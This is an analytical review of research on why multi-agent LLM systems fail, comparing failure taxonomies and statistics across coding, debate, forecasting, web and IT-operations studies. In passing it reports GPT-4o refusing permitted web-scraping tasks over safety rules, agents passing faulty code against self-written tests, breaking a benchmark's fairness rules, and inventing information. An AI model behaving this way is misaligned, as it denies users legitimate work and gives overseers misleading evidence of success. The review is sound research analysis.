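To find out why projects failed, software testing experts reviewed 360 of them, covering ten applications for each combination of framework and model. (The division of labour in the appendix adds up to only 300.) They examined the finished application and its code, so their categories describe faults in the product, not in the agents' conversation. Code can be inconsistent, with missing or conflicting parts. A required feature can be missing, or present but not built as required. A feature can also mostly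 work but get details wrong, such as how a calculator handles two operators entered in a row.

The appendix gives counts for two of the models. Each cell lists the counts of inconsistent code, missing features, misaligned features and wrong details, in that order.

| Framework | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0 / 3 / 9 / 22 | 12 / 5 / 20 / 11 |
| GPT-Engineer | 2 / 1 / 13 / 18 | 3 / 2 / 21 / 18 |
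| Self-Collaboration | 1 / 0 / 12 / 20 | 12 / 0 / 21 / 10 |
| MapCoder | 1 / 0 / 3 / 26 | 44 / 0 / 0 / 2 |
| ChatDev | 3 / 0 / 8 / 24 | 12 / 0 / 15 / 0 |
| MetaGPT | 36 / 15 / 0 / 3 | 21 / 33 / 0 / 0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, all the frameworks except MetaGPT have similar failure profiles, in which wrong details are the most common fault and inconsistent code is rare. The frameworks differ far more with Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model that satisfied 22% of requirements without a framework, compared with 45% for GPT-4o-mini. Inconsistent code accounts for 44 of MapCoder's 46 faults with Qwen2.5-7B, up from one case with GPT-4o-mini, but for only three of GPT-Engineer's 44. MapCoder prompts the model to recall similar projects before it starts, and Liu and colleagues found that these examples often share only a general theme with the task and add noise. A weaker model may be less able to ignore them.

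This is the reverse of the Berkeley result, in which the weaker model made two frameworks look more alike. Evidently, differences between frameworks do not always shrink when the model is weaker. The two studies also count failures differently. Each failed requirement in *E2EDev* seems to receive a single error type, so a framework that fails every requirement can still have a distinctive mix of errors. In the Berkeley data, a run that fails badly enough receives most of the labels, whichever framework produced it.

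The review also explains MetaGPT's collapse in more detail than the MAST counts could. Of its failures, 44% involved inconsistent code, 25% missing requirements and 31% incomplete or inconsistent implementations. In over 43% of the inconsistent-code cases, the programming agent had ignored the file structure that the architect agent prescribed. The product manager agent repeatedly rewrote or shortened the user's requirements, though it was told to restate them. Because the benchmark's tests find buttons and displays by the exact identifiers in the requirements, a small change of wording can make a working feature fail the tests.

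MetaGPT had the same trouble with much smaller tasks. On HumanEval with GPT-4o, it solved 46% of problems, while ChatDev solved 91%. Nearly 30% of MetaGPT's outputs did not use the required function name. With Qwen-Max, a larger model in the Qwen2.5 family, the scores were much closer, at 82% for MetaGPT and 89% for ChatDev. Passing a specification through several roles is risky, and some models handle that risk better than others. These results count against the idea that operating procedures keep MetaGPT close to the task specification, although it broke the specification less often than ChatDev on ProgramDev-v2 with Qwen.

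Some of the gap may also reflect how well each framework's default settings suited web pages. Liu and colleagues rewrote prompts in Self-Collaboration and MapCoder, which were originally limited to Python, but ran ChatDev and MetaGPT unmodified. A developer who adapted MetaGPT to the benchmark might see a very different mix of failures.

Their explanation for ChatDev has a similar weakness to the Berkeley explanations. They found that ChatDev and the plain language model left out required features most often, and they attribute ChatDev's omissions to a programming agent that receives general guidance but not the detailed analysis of the requirements. That finding comes from GPT-4o and two of the larger Qwen models. With the two models in the table, ChatDev has no missing features, even though its programming agent received the same restricted information.

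### Debates that differ in one feature

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead varies individual features of a single basic design, in which agents debate a question for up to five rounds. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In later rounds, it sees the other agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise its own answer. The debate ends when the agents agree. If they still disagree after the last round, a moderator chooses the answer.

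To measure the effect of a feature, the researchers compared pairs of set-ups that were meant to differ only in that feature. Both set-ups in a pair received the same questions, so neither could look better because its questions were easier. For particular errors, the researchers measured how often a debate both failed and showed the error.

Retrieval, which lets agents look up documents, had by far the largest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Both rates are averages over four teams on each dataset. The paper's accuracy table shows that retrieval raised accuracy by between 34 and 46 percentage points for every team on both datasets.

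In the matched comparisons, retrieval reduced how often debates failed with premature consensus. Other failures fell by more, so consensus errors such as this one made up a higher proportion of errors in failed debates when agents had tools. The higher proportion therefore does not show that tools make agents worse at reaching agreement.

Features of the team itself had much less effect on the failure rate:

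- **More agents.** Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often failed to recover after an agent declined to answer, and more often overrode a correct minority.
- **A supervisor.** Adding a hierarchy reduced oscillation, where the group switches back and forth between answers. It did not reduce failures overall.
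- **Assigned roles.** Giving agents roles such as skeptic or verifier had no detectable effect.

In the raw figures, three-agent groups overrode an initially correct minority in 11.4% of debates, and seven-agent groups did so in 17.7%. Cases where a correct minority won against a wrong majority fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. Yet two of the most common errors, premature consensus and sticking to a wrong interpretation after a correction, did not change measurably with team size, hierarchy or roles.

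Some of these comparisons are less controlled than the method suggests. The three-agent base team used two Llama models and a Mistral model. The seven-agent team added four other models, including the much larger gpt-oss-120B. Team size and the mix of models therefore changed together, so the result describes the effect of adding these particular agents. The paper also describes differences between single-model and mixed-model teams, but according to an appendix, the two kinds of team worked on different questions and the matched analysis leaves them out.

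On HotpotQA, the basic three-agent team answered 39% of questions correctly with neither roles nor tools, 71% with roles, and 74% with tools but no roles. Comparing the first two results can overstate the effect of roles, because the roles in the study included a retriever and an evidence reader, so the agents in those runs probably had access to documents as well.

Retrieval also differs from the other changes because it gives agents new information, whereas a supervisor or a larger team changes what they do with the information they have. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) make this distinction central to their experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They adopt Ao and colleagues' argument that if two designs differ in both organisation and access to information, a difference in their results cannot show which of these caused it.

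### Predicting failures from a configuration

If particular designs reliably led to particular failures, a builder could predict a system's weak points before running it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down the weak points they expected in five ways of organising agents, then tested their predictions by running all five on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and the same basic prompt, and none could search the web.

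They did not count failure modes. Each system gave a probability that an event would happen, and the researchers scored it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not as 0. Lower is better. The score can be split into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

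Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high when, for instance, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Two designs can have the same score with different combinations of calibration error and resolution, and the authors treat this combination as a design's failure signature.

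| Design | How it works | Prediction | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer separately, and the software averages their forecasts | Moderate error, high resolution | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Peer-critique debate | Agents read each other's forecasts and revise them | Error and resolution both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | A planner splits up the question and combines the answers | Low error, moderate resolution | 0.025 | 0.112 |
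| Sequential pipeline | Agents research, analyse and forecast in turn | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Consensus alignment | Agents revise until they nearly agree | Very low error relative to the point of agreement, very low resolution | 0.026 | 0.094 |

The authors count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. The ensemble did roughly what they expected, but the orchestrator did not, since its calibration error was the second highest. They predicted that everything in the pipeline would depend on its first stage, but they never varied the quality of that stage, so the experiment cannot test the prediction. For consensus alignment, they predicted very low calibration error, though only relative to the point where the agents converge, and observed the highest of the five.

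The two designs in which agents revise their forecasts towards each other did have the lowest resolution, as predicted. This agrees with the debate study's finding that groups often override correct minorities. On one question, about the price of crude oil, the three other designs gave the eventual outcome probabilities of 55% to 85%, while debate gave it 12% and consensus alignment 15%. The differences were small overall, though, and with 100 questions none of the ten pairwise comparisons of Brier scores was statistically significant.

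The experiment controls information better than most, but the amount of computation still varied. The pipeline used about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per question, and the ensemble used about 15,000. The authors regard this difference as a natural consequence of each design. That is reasonable for someone choosing between designs, but it makes it harder to explain why one did better. Consensus alignment also used about 15,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the ensemble, although its three agents could take up to three rounds. They probably often stopped after one, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about prolonged negotiation. The authors also report that no run triggered the cut-off of 12,000 tokens per question, which is hard to reconcile with averages above 15,000.

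Nechepurenko and Shuvalov connect their results to MAST, suggesting that designs with a lot of discussion between agents are prone to inter-agent misalignment, and that a fixed pipeline is prone to verification failures because later stages do not check earlier ones. Their evidence is three questions on which the designs disagreed most. In one, about an American football game, four designs gave a probability of 50% and the pipeline gave 25% with no real evidence. The outcome was yes. They interpret the pipeline's answer as a failure to check the earlier stages' work.

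However, nobody labelled the traces with MAST, and one of the three matches uses the wrong definition. The paper assigns a case of consensus alignment to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding.

The ChatDev and MetaGPT counts are a better test of the suggestion, and they support it only in part. MetaGPT, which works like an assembly line, has mostly verification failures with Qwen, but with CodeLlama they make up only 24% of its labels. ChatDev, whose agents work in conversation, has only 12% of its labels under inter-agent misalignment with Qwen and 35% with CodeLlama. The configuration alone would not have been enough to predict either profile. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have published the full traces of all 500 runs, so other researchers could label them with MAST and test the predictions directly.

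## Comparing coding, mathematics, web and other tasks

Failure profiles clearly vary with the task, sometimes as much between two coding tasks as between coding and something else. But studies can rarely show that the task alone caused the difference, because few frameworks can both write software and browse the web, and a change of task usually also changes the agents, tools and failure labels. Frameworks are easier to compare. ChatDev and MetaGPT, for example, both write software, so researchers can give them the same programs to write.

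### One framework on three sets of questions

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has one comparison meant to change only the task. Cemri and colleagues report the number of labels per trace in each category for AG2 with GPT-4o on GSM (school mathematics word problems), MMLU and OlympiadBench (much harder competition problems). Dividing each number by the total gives that category's share of the labels.

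| Benchmark | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | All labels per trace | Label shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.23 | 24 / 60 / 17 |
| MMLU | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 40 / 38 / 22 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 3.07 | 39 / 39 / 22 |

In the table, most faults on GSM's easy mathematics problems arise between agents, and GSM has more inter-agent failures than the other two benchmarks. But Cemri and colleagues write that it had far fewer. A misprint could explain the discrepancy. If GSM's figure for inter-agent failures were 0.33 instead of 1.33, it would match the text, the shares would be 43/27/30, and GSM would have the smallest share of inter-agent faults instead of the largest.

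It is also unclear which base model was used for each benchmark. The dataset's configuration table lists GPT-4o only for the AG2 runs on OlympiadBench. For MMLU it lists GPT-4o-mini, and for GSM it lists 30 traces with GPT-4 and 193 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GSM row probably comes from the 30 GPT-4 traces, because its three figures correspond exactly to 16, 40 and 11 labels in 30 traces. Figures from a much larger sample would fit thirtieths this well only about one time in forty. But the researchers also ran AG2 with GPT-4o on GSM problems when they tested new prompts, so the row could come from those runs. If the configuration table is right, each benchmark was run with a different model.

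Two findings hold despite these problems. GSM has about half as many system design labels per trace as the other benchmarks, in both the table and the text. The total number of labels also rises with difficulty, even if the GSM figure is a misprint. MMLU and OlympiadBench have almost the same shares, which might mean that AG2's two-agent set-up has its own typical profile, but this is uncertain because the model may have changed.

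Every question in the three benchmarks has one answer that a script can check, so even a well-controlled comparison would cover a narrow range of tasks. The framework may also suit some of the benchmarks better than others. AG2's MathChat prompt instructs the agents to solve a mathematics problem with Python. If the researchers kept it for MMLU, which includes subjects such as law and history, the prompt may have caused some of the faults there.

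### Debates on eight datasets

Pitre and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, labelling 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, questions that need facts from several documents, and short programming problems. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, were especially frequent in question answering. Debates on coding, finance and multi-document questions had more reasoning errors and more misuse of tools or evidence. Failures to recover from a mistake were common on every dataset and appeared in 94.9% of failed debates overall.

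The 94.9% figure is partly a result of how the researchers chose the debates. They kept only those that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, so the agents nearly always had a chance to correct a mistake and missed it. The label is still somewhat informative, since only 37% of a sample of successful debates had it. But it is of little use for comparing tasks, because almost every failed debate has it.

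The more detailed labels separate the tasks better:

| Dataset | Failure | Failed debates on this dataset | Failed debates elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | Calculation or representation error | 25.9% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Edge case handled wrongly | 27.9% | 3.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Failed repair of a computation | 37.1% | 11.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | Failed recovery after disagreement | 31.9% | 18.3% |

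Most of these differences are unsurprising, because financial questions need arithmetic and programs have edge cases. But the typical faults differ between the two programming datasets, so "coding" is too broad a category to have a single failure profile.

How often groups recovered from a wrong start also varied by task. When the first-round majority was wrong, the group still reached the right answer in 61% of debates on medical questions, 42% on HotpotQA, 29% on MMLU, about 20% on FinQA and MuSiQue, and 11% on ethics. Groups were also most likely to abandon a correct majority answer on ethics, doing so in 17% of the debates that began with one, compared with 3% on MMLU. Groups can look up medical facts in the textbooks that the experiment supplied, but they have nothing similar to settle ethical disagreements.

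The medical result needs some caution because the first majority was right in only 7% of those debates, worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Many of the first answers may have been missing or unreadable. If so, a "recovery" was often just the first usable answer.

The models, tools and agent roles also varied between datasets. Agents had a calculator for finance and textbooks for medicine, and some programming runs used writers, reviewers and editors instead of equal debaters. Each profile therefore reflects both the dataset and the team of agents that worked on it.

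### Web crawling, data analysis and file operations

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) tested the same teams on three types of coding task. It ran three off-the-shelf frameworks (TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen) on 34 tasks, once with GPT-4o and once with the smaller GPT-4o mini. About half of the 204 runs succeeded.

They report success rates for each framework, model and task type. The percentages imply 12 web crawling tasks, 18 data analysis tasks and four file operations, which gives these totals:

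| Task type | Runs | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawling | 72 | 50 | 69% |
| Data analysis | 108 | 47 | 44% |
| File operations | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Lu and colleagues sorted the 104 failures into 19 causes, grouped by whether they arose in planning, in execution or in the final response. They do not break down the causes by task type. Web crawling accounted for 35% of the runs but 48% of the failures, so it influenced the taxonomy most. File operations accounted for only seven failures, too few to show which causes are typical of that task.

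Their examples do suggest that the tasks fail in different ways. In one web crawling task, the agent had to count the functions listed on a page of technical documentation. Its code counted every HTML list of a certain type, including navigation lists. Large web pages could also push earlier messages out of the model's context. GPT-4o sometimes made a valid plan for a crawling task and then stopped because its safety rules discouraged web scraping. The smaller model succeeded in 14 of 36 runs on these tasks, compared with eight for GPT-4o.

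In a data analysis task, an extra space in a column name caused an error. The agent tried another way to get the value, which also failed, and kept going until it ran out of rounds. An annotator using MAST could label this as step repetition, although the original error came from the data.

### The failure from which a run does not recover

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of tasks by labelling only the critical failure in each run, defined as the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover. In one example, a web agent could not download a PDF, so the orchestrator passed the job to a file agent. The file agent downloaded the document and then tried to open it at a path that did not exist. The wrong path was the critical failure, because the agents had recovered from the download problem.

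The researchers read 170 failed runs by hand. Of these, 39 came from τ-bench, in which a single agent handles retail requests from a simulated customer. Another 44 came from Magentic-One on tasks involving web pages and files, and 42 came from Flash, a multi-agent system for handling incidents in cloud services.

| Critical failure | τ-bench (retail) | Flash (cloud incidents) | Magentic-One (web and files) |
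|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the output of a tool or another agent | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Lacked information needed for the task | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Invented or altered information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Blocked by a safety policy or website | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Lost connection to a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
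| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% |

Misread outputs and ignored instructions together account for 41% to 57% of critical failures in each of the three domains. They account for two-thirds of critical failures in the remaining 45 runs, which Barke and colleagues took from the MAST data and another public collection. The differences between domains come mostly from the agents' environments, where customers leave out details, websites block automated visitors and cloud services lose connections. MAST has no failure mode for a blocked website or a lost connection, so a comparison based on its labels would miss some of the clearest differences between these tasks.

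Counting only the critical failure in each run also keeps Magentic-One from dominating the comparison. Its 44 runs contained 295 failures, 73% of the total across the three domains, but only 35% of the critical failures.

Barke and colleagues also applied their automated diagnosis to 1,022 MAST traces. The most common failure it found was not following the plan, and it placed the critical step early in AppWorld runs and late in Magentic-One runs. These results are rough, because on the hand-labelled runs the automated category matched the human one in only 46% of Magentic-One cases and 66% of Flash cases.

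### Labels that fit only one kind of work

In the most extreme comparison, three systems have almost no failure types in common. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined failed cases from AutoGen-Code, which writes code; RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults in running software; and SWE-Agent, which fixes bugs in existing projects.

| Failure type | AutoGen-Code | RCLAgent | SWE-Agent |
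|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 48.3% | 0% | 46.2% |
| Decomposition error | 34.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round limit reached | 17.2% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Critical trace missed | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Metrics query error | 0% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Localization error | 0% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Editing error | 0% | 0% | 25.6% |

RCLAgent shares nothing with SWE-Agent and only the round limit with AutoGen-Code. The samples may be very small, since the percentages are consistent with 29, 19 and 39 failed cases.

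Much of the contrast comes from the labels. A system that does not query metrics cannot make a metrics query error. Missing a critical trace also seems similar to a localization error, since in both the agent fails to find the fault's location. If one label covered both, RCLAgent and SWE-Agent would overlap by 28%. The three systems would probably look even more alike under MAST, because its modes describe general behaviour, such as repeating steps or checking badly, and none is for incorrect code.

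Specific labels help Zhang and colleagues recognise a failure that the same system has had before. A developer fixing SWE-Agent also learns more from "localization error" than from "task derailment". But the table can't show how different the three kinds of work are, because the answer depends on the labels.

### Why the task changes the profile

*UniACE* (2026), which evaluates agents on benchmarks for databases, customer service, web research and teamwork, also found that failure profiles depend on both the task and the model. Four features of a task help explain its effect on failures: whether the agents can check their answer, whether repeating a step is useful, how long runs are, and what the tools and environment allow.

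Programming tasks usually come with tests, but verification failures still occur. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) studied coding agents that keep building on their own code. The agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. If an agent misreads the specification and writes tests based on that misreading, its faulty code will pass them. In successful runs, agents tended to check their work against something independent of their own expectations. Coding systems may therefore check often and still approve faulty work, whereas an agent answering an open question may have no tests to run.

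On a website, an agent often has to rely on what the page displays. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites so that each task tested a particular skill. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same set of agents faced all the skills. Six text-based agents had 1,841 failed runs, with these shares for three of the failure modes:

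| Skill tested | Failed runs | Accepted a misleading sign of success | Stopped too early | Retried in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right page element | 636 | 70% | 11% | 6% |
| Going back after a wrong turn | 289 | 75% | 13% | 3% |
| Keeping track of the current state | 284 | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| Verifying the result | 253 | 59% | 14% | 4% |
| Planning | 161 | 57% | 17% | 9% |
| Exploring | 134 | 49% | 16% | 10% |
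| Waiting patiently | 84 | 44% | 12% | 25% |

Retry loops account for a quarter of failures on tasks that require patience, but no more than 10% on tasks that require any other skill. An agent that mistakes a slow page for a broken one tends to try again. The right amount of repetition depends on the task. Running tests after every edit is good practice in programming, and reloading a page once may be sensible. MAST counts repetition as a failure only if it is unnecessary, so the annotator has to know the task well enough to tell whether it was.

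The length of a run alone does not explain how many failures it contains. In Barke and colleagues' data, τ-bench runs had a median of 36 steps and averaged 1.3 failures, while Magentic-One runs had a median of 33 steps and averaged 6.7 failures. One Magentic-One run contained 22 because the web agent repeatedly failed to find information for a certain date, and the orchestrator then repeatedly tried to get it by e-mail. τ-bench's retail tools return structured records, which probably makes such repeated failed searches less likely.

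A long run can also be the result of a failure. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), agents that failed to fix a software issue took on average 3.5 times as many steps as agents that succeeded, often because they were stuck in a loop. But in *Multi-step SWE*, when the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing runs lasted about equally long, and the failing agents usually had time left. Failure profiles from these two coding benchmarks would therefore differ, with repetition prominent in the first and stopping too soon prominent in the second.

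Failures also vary with the software that agents work on. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asked agents to make existing applications faster and classified the runs that scored zero.

| Reason for a zero score | Social | RobotShop |
|---|---|---|
| No performance gain | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Broke the benchmark's fairness rules | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Program gave incorrect results | 44.2% | 3.1% |
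| Program did not build | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| Program did not start | 0% | 1.0% |

One would have to move 57% of the Social application's failures to a different category to match the profile for RobotShop, which is about the same as the difference between ChatDev and MetaGPT with Qwen on small programs. In a third application, PetClinic, more than a quarter of the zero scores were start-up failures, because PetClinic starts slowly and often missed a time limit after the agents had changed it. The study concludes that the application largely determines the mix of failures.

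### Moving a team tuned for one domain to another

Each framework suits some tasks better than others, so using the same one for every task does not make a comparison neutral. Jang and Kim (2026) tested this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* with adaptive systems, in which software uses a small set of training examples to choose the agents' roles and connections. They tuned teams for six domains (law, detective puzzles, multi-document questions, science, mathematics and common sense) and tested each team on all six.

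The tuning method AgentDropout starts with a densely connected team and removes agents or connections that seem unnecessary. With gpt-oss-20B as the base model, the team tuned on legal questions answered 63.5% of them correctly and averaged 55.8% in the other domains. The team tuned on common-sense questions, which have true-or-false answers, scored 72.5% on those but below 1% on law, detective puzzles and science, because tuning had led it to use an answer format that those tasks do not accept. A common-sense team tuned with another method, AFlow, scored between 34% and 56% in the other domains, so the failure depended on how the tuning method built the team.

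To find out what went wrong after a move, So and colleagues had a language model assign MAST labels to 100 AgentDropout traces. Six failure modes involving roles and connections, including breaking one's role and repeating steps, accounted for 59.1% of the errors. In one trace, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to calculate the efficiency of a heat engine. In another, a validator ignored the earlier agents' work and solved the problem again.

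The researchers take the 59.1% to mean that a change of domain mainly disrupts roles and the flow of information. But they report no such breakdown for teams working in their own domains, so the share might have been just as high before the change. Many of MAST's failure modes also concern roles and communication, so an annotator who uses it will tend to find such faults.

A second experiment supports their interpretation better. In it, So and colleagues replaced either the roles or the connections of a team working in its own domain with those of a team from another domain. New roles lowered accuracy by an average of 13.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for new connections. The exception was multi-document questions, where new connections lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, probably because agents there depend more on facts that other agents have found. The experiment covered only text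 questions, so teams that browse the web or use tools might respond differently.

### What web studies add

The Berkeley dataset contains little evidence about web tasks because only its Magentic-One runs involve browsing, and many of those also depend on files or calculation.

*Magentic-One* (2024) compares its system's errors across several benchmarks and reports that one type was especially common on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, where agents could misread page layouts and take inefficient routes. *OWL* (2025) reports that, among only 52 errors its system made on the GAIA benchmark, limited tools caused 33%, poor planning 21% and the limits of the base model 19%. Both systems use a planner that directs specialist agents, but the papers use separately chosen error categories, so their results can't be compared directly.

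Some of the pattern seems to extend beyond the web. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) identified which agent was responsible for each failure in Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent. The agents that acted on the outside world caused about half of the failures. In Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, these were the agents that browsed and collected information, and in SWE-Agent, the agent that edited code.

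Most newer web studies examine single agents, so they can't show how often web agents fail to communicate with each other, but they do show how varied web tasks are. In *GTA* (2026), which has long tasks spread over many pages, 90 of 100 failed runs did not reach every required page. *WebNavigator* (2026) gave its agent a map of the website and found that navigation caused only 12.4% of failures on WebArena. In 58.7% of failures, the agent reached the right page but made a mistake there, such as overlooking a condition or giving a wrong answer. The tasks and the map could both account for the difference between the two studies' results.

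Results can also differ between websites in the same benchmark. *WebXSkill* (2026) gave agents reusable sequences of actions for WebArena, which ran correctly 96% of the time on the shopping site but only 52% on the site for managing web content. On the second site, 80% of the tasks affected by the most common fault still succeeded, so an annotator who counted failed steps would greatly overstate how often tasks failed there.

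Current agents can complete much of a task and still fail it. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, three agents built mainly for coding, on 300 web tasks. In 59% of the graded failures, the agent earned partial credit. In typical cases, it prepared a record without saving it, created a file locally without uploading it, or reported an answer when the task was to update a page. These failures resemble MAST's premature termination, but they take a form that would rarely occur when writing a small program.

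Problems accessing live websites can change the mix of failures more than the agent's behavior does. Two studies each examined 100 runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real sites. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), 51% of failures came from blocked access, pages that did not load and similar problems. In *BrowserForge* (2026), 9% of runs ended because of blocked access, and 71% fell into unproductive repetition, such as clicking the same thing again. The *OpenWebRL* runs did not use a browser service that helps agents avoid detection. *BrowserForge* used a priority rule to place each run in a single category, so a run that was both blocked and repetitive may have been counted under only one of the two.

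Some recorded failures come from the site or the reference answer rather than from a mistake by the agent. In *WebFovea* (2026), 16 of 100 public tasks used sites that the researchers could not reach, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or defined a quantity differently. Comparisons between web agents and coding agents should separate such cases first. Excluding access problems in *OpenWebRL* would raise the share of failures due to reasoning and knowledge errors from 27% to 55%, and the share due to errors in reading or operating the page from 13% to 27%.

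## Changing the base model, from weak to strong

Developers replace the base model inside a framework much more often than they redesign the framework, so a published failure profile usually describes a model that its readers no longer use. With better models, agents make fewer kinds of mistake in each failed run, and some faults, such as losing the conversation history, nearly disappear. Mistakes that the agents don't notice tend to make up a larger share of those that remain. However, most of this evidence comes from single agents, and it doesn't cover the strongest current models.

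### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on the 100 small programs of ProgramDev-v2, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude and substantially fewer inter-agent misalignment failures. Both models had many task verification failures, though GPT-4o had slightly fewer. Verification failures must therefore have made up a larger share of GPT-4o's failure labels than of Claude's.

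The paper suggests that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or working out what other agents need. MetaGPT dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, so its prompts may also suit OpenAI's models better.

This 2025 result is weak evidence of what happens as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model by nine months, had more failures, and both models are now long out of date. Readers also can't easily check the comparison using the public labels, because the apparent copying error seems to give both MetaGPT samples the same total.

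### Whether better models would remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not remove all these failures. They base this on research about badly structured human organisations, and their own evidence is that redesigning ChatDev improved results with the same model. The argument from organisations would apply even more strongly to agents acting for different owners, because the owners' aims can conflict however capable the agents are.

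That experiment shows that design matters, but a stronger model might have brought the same gain, since the researchers did not run the original ChatDev with one. Their AG2 experiment comes closer to testing this. Switching the unmodified system from GPT-4 to GPT-4o did not raise its accuracy, while better prompts added about five percentage points with either model. But the two models may have been about equally good at school mathematics. The other redesign, a team of three specialised agents, produced a statistically significant gain only with GPT-4o, so the value of a design also depended on the model.

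The opposing view is that many of the failure modes are symptoms of weak models. An agent that loses track of a conversation or acts against its own plan might stop doing so with a better model, even in a badly designed framework. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from the limits of current models, but say they concentrated on patterns that better design could help with. This choice limits what their percentages can show about causes, because if a taxonomy mostly contains faults that designers can address, most of the labelled failures will look like design faults.

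The two views imply different changes in the failure profile, though neither side has made numerical predictions. If a framework's organisation determines the mix of failures, a better model should reduce all categories by about the same proportion. If the failures come from weaknesses in the model, failures of memory, consistency and instruction-following should decline first. Verification failures would then make up a growing share of the total, because checking an answer can be as hard as producing it.

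To see the difference, take the pooled Berkeley shares at three labels per trace, and suppose that a better model halves the number of labels:

| | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | Labels per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1.32 (44%) | 0.96 (32%) | 0.72 (24%) | 3.0 |
| Better model, all categories halve | 0.66 (44%) | 0.48 (32%) | 0.36 (24%) | 1.5 |
| Better model, verification stays the same | 0.45 (30%) | 0.33 (22%) | 0.72 (48%) | 1.5 |

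Some shift towards verification failures would happen almost automatically with a stronger base model. As loops and breakdowns become rarer, a larger share of failed runs will end in a finished but wrong answer. Agents can correct the mistakes they notice, so such an answer contains at least one mistake that no check caught.

### Three models diagnosing outages

Researchers at IBM and Berkeley used MAST to compare three models in the same agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted a first version of the study in December 2025, and Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) published another, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, two months later. The traces come from ITBench, IBM's benchmark for IT operations. In each run, an agent built with OpenAI's Codex investigates an outage in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The agent queries logs and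 metrics, then names up to about five likely causes. The researchers measured recall, the share of the true causes that the agent named.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% | 94% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

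The 92% for Kimi-K2 is a share of failed runs. Sebin and colleagues do not make clear whether the other percentages in the last two rows are shares of all runs or only of failed ones. This hardly matters for GPT-OSS-120B, because its mean recall of 12.4% means that at most about one run in eight can have found every cause. It could matter more for Gemini-3-Flash.

Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated, typically a single faulty check at the end of a coherent investigation. They describe GPT-OSS-120B's as cascading, with a small mismatch between reasoning and action leading the agent to break the task specification and then drift off the task. Both descriptions go somewhat beyond the counts. Gemini's failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes, so most probably had more than one problem. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number of modes in a run can't establish that one caused another.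 The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-OSS-120B failed on nearly every incident, while Gemini probably failed mostly on the hardest ones. If harder incidents produce more faults, the gap between the models on the same incidents is even larger than these figures indicate.

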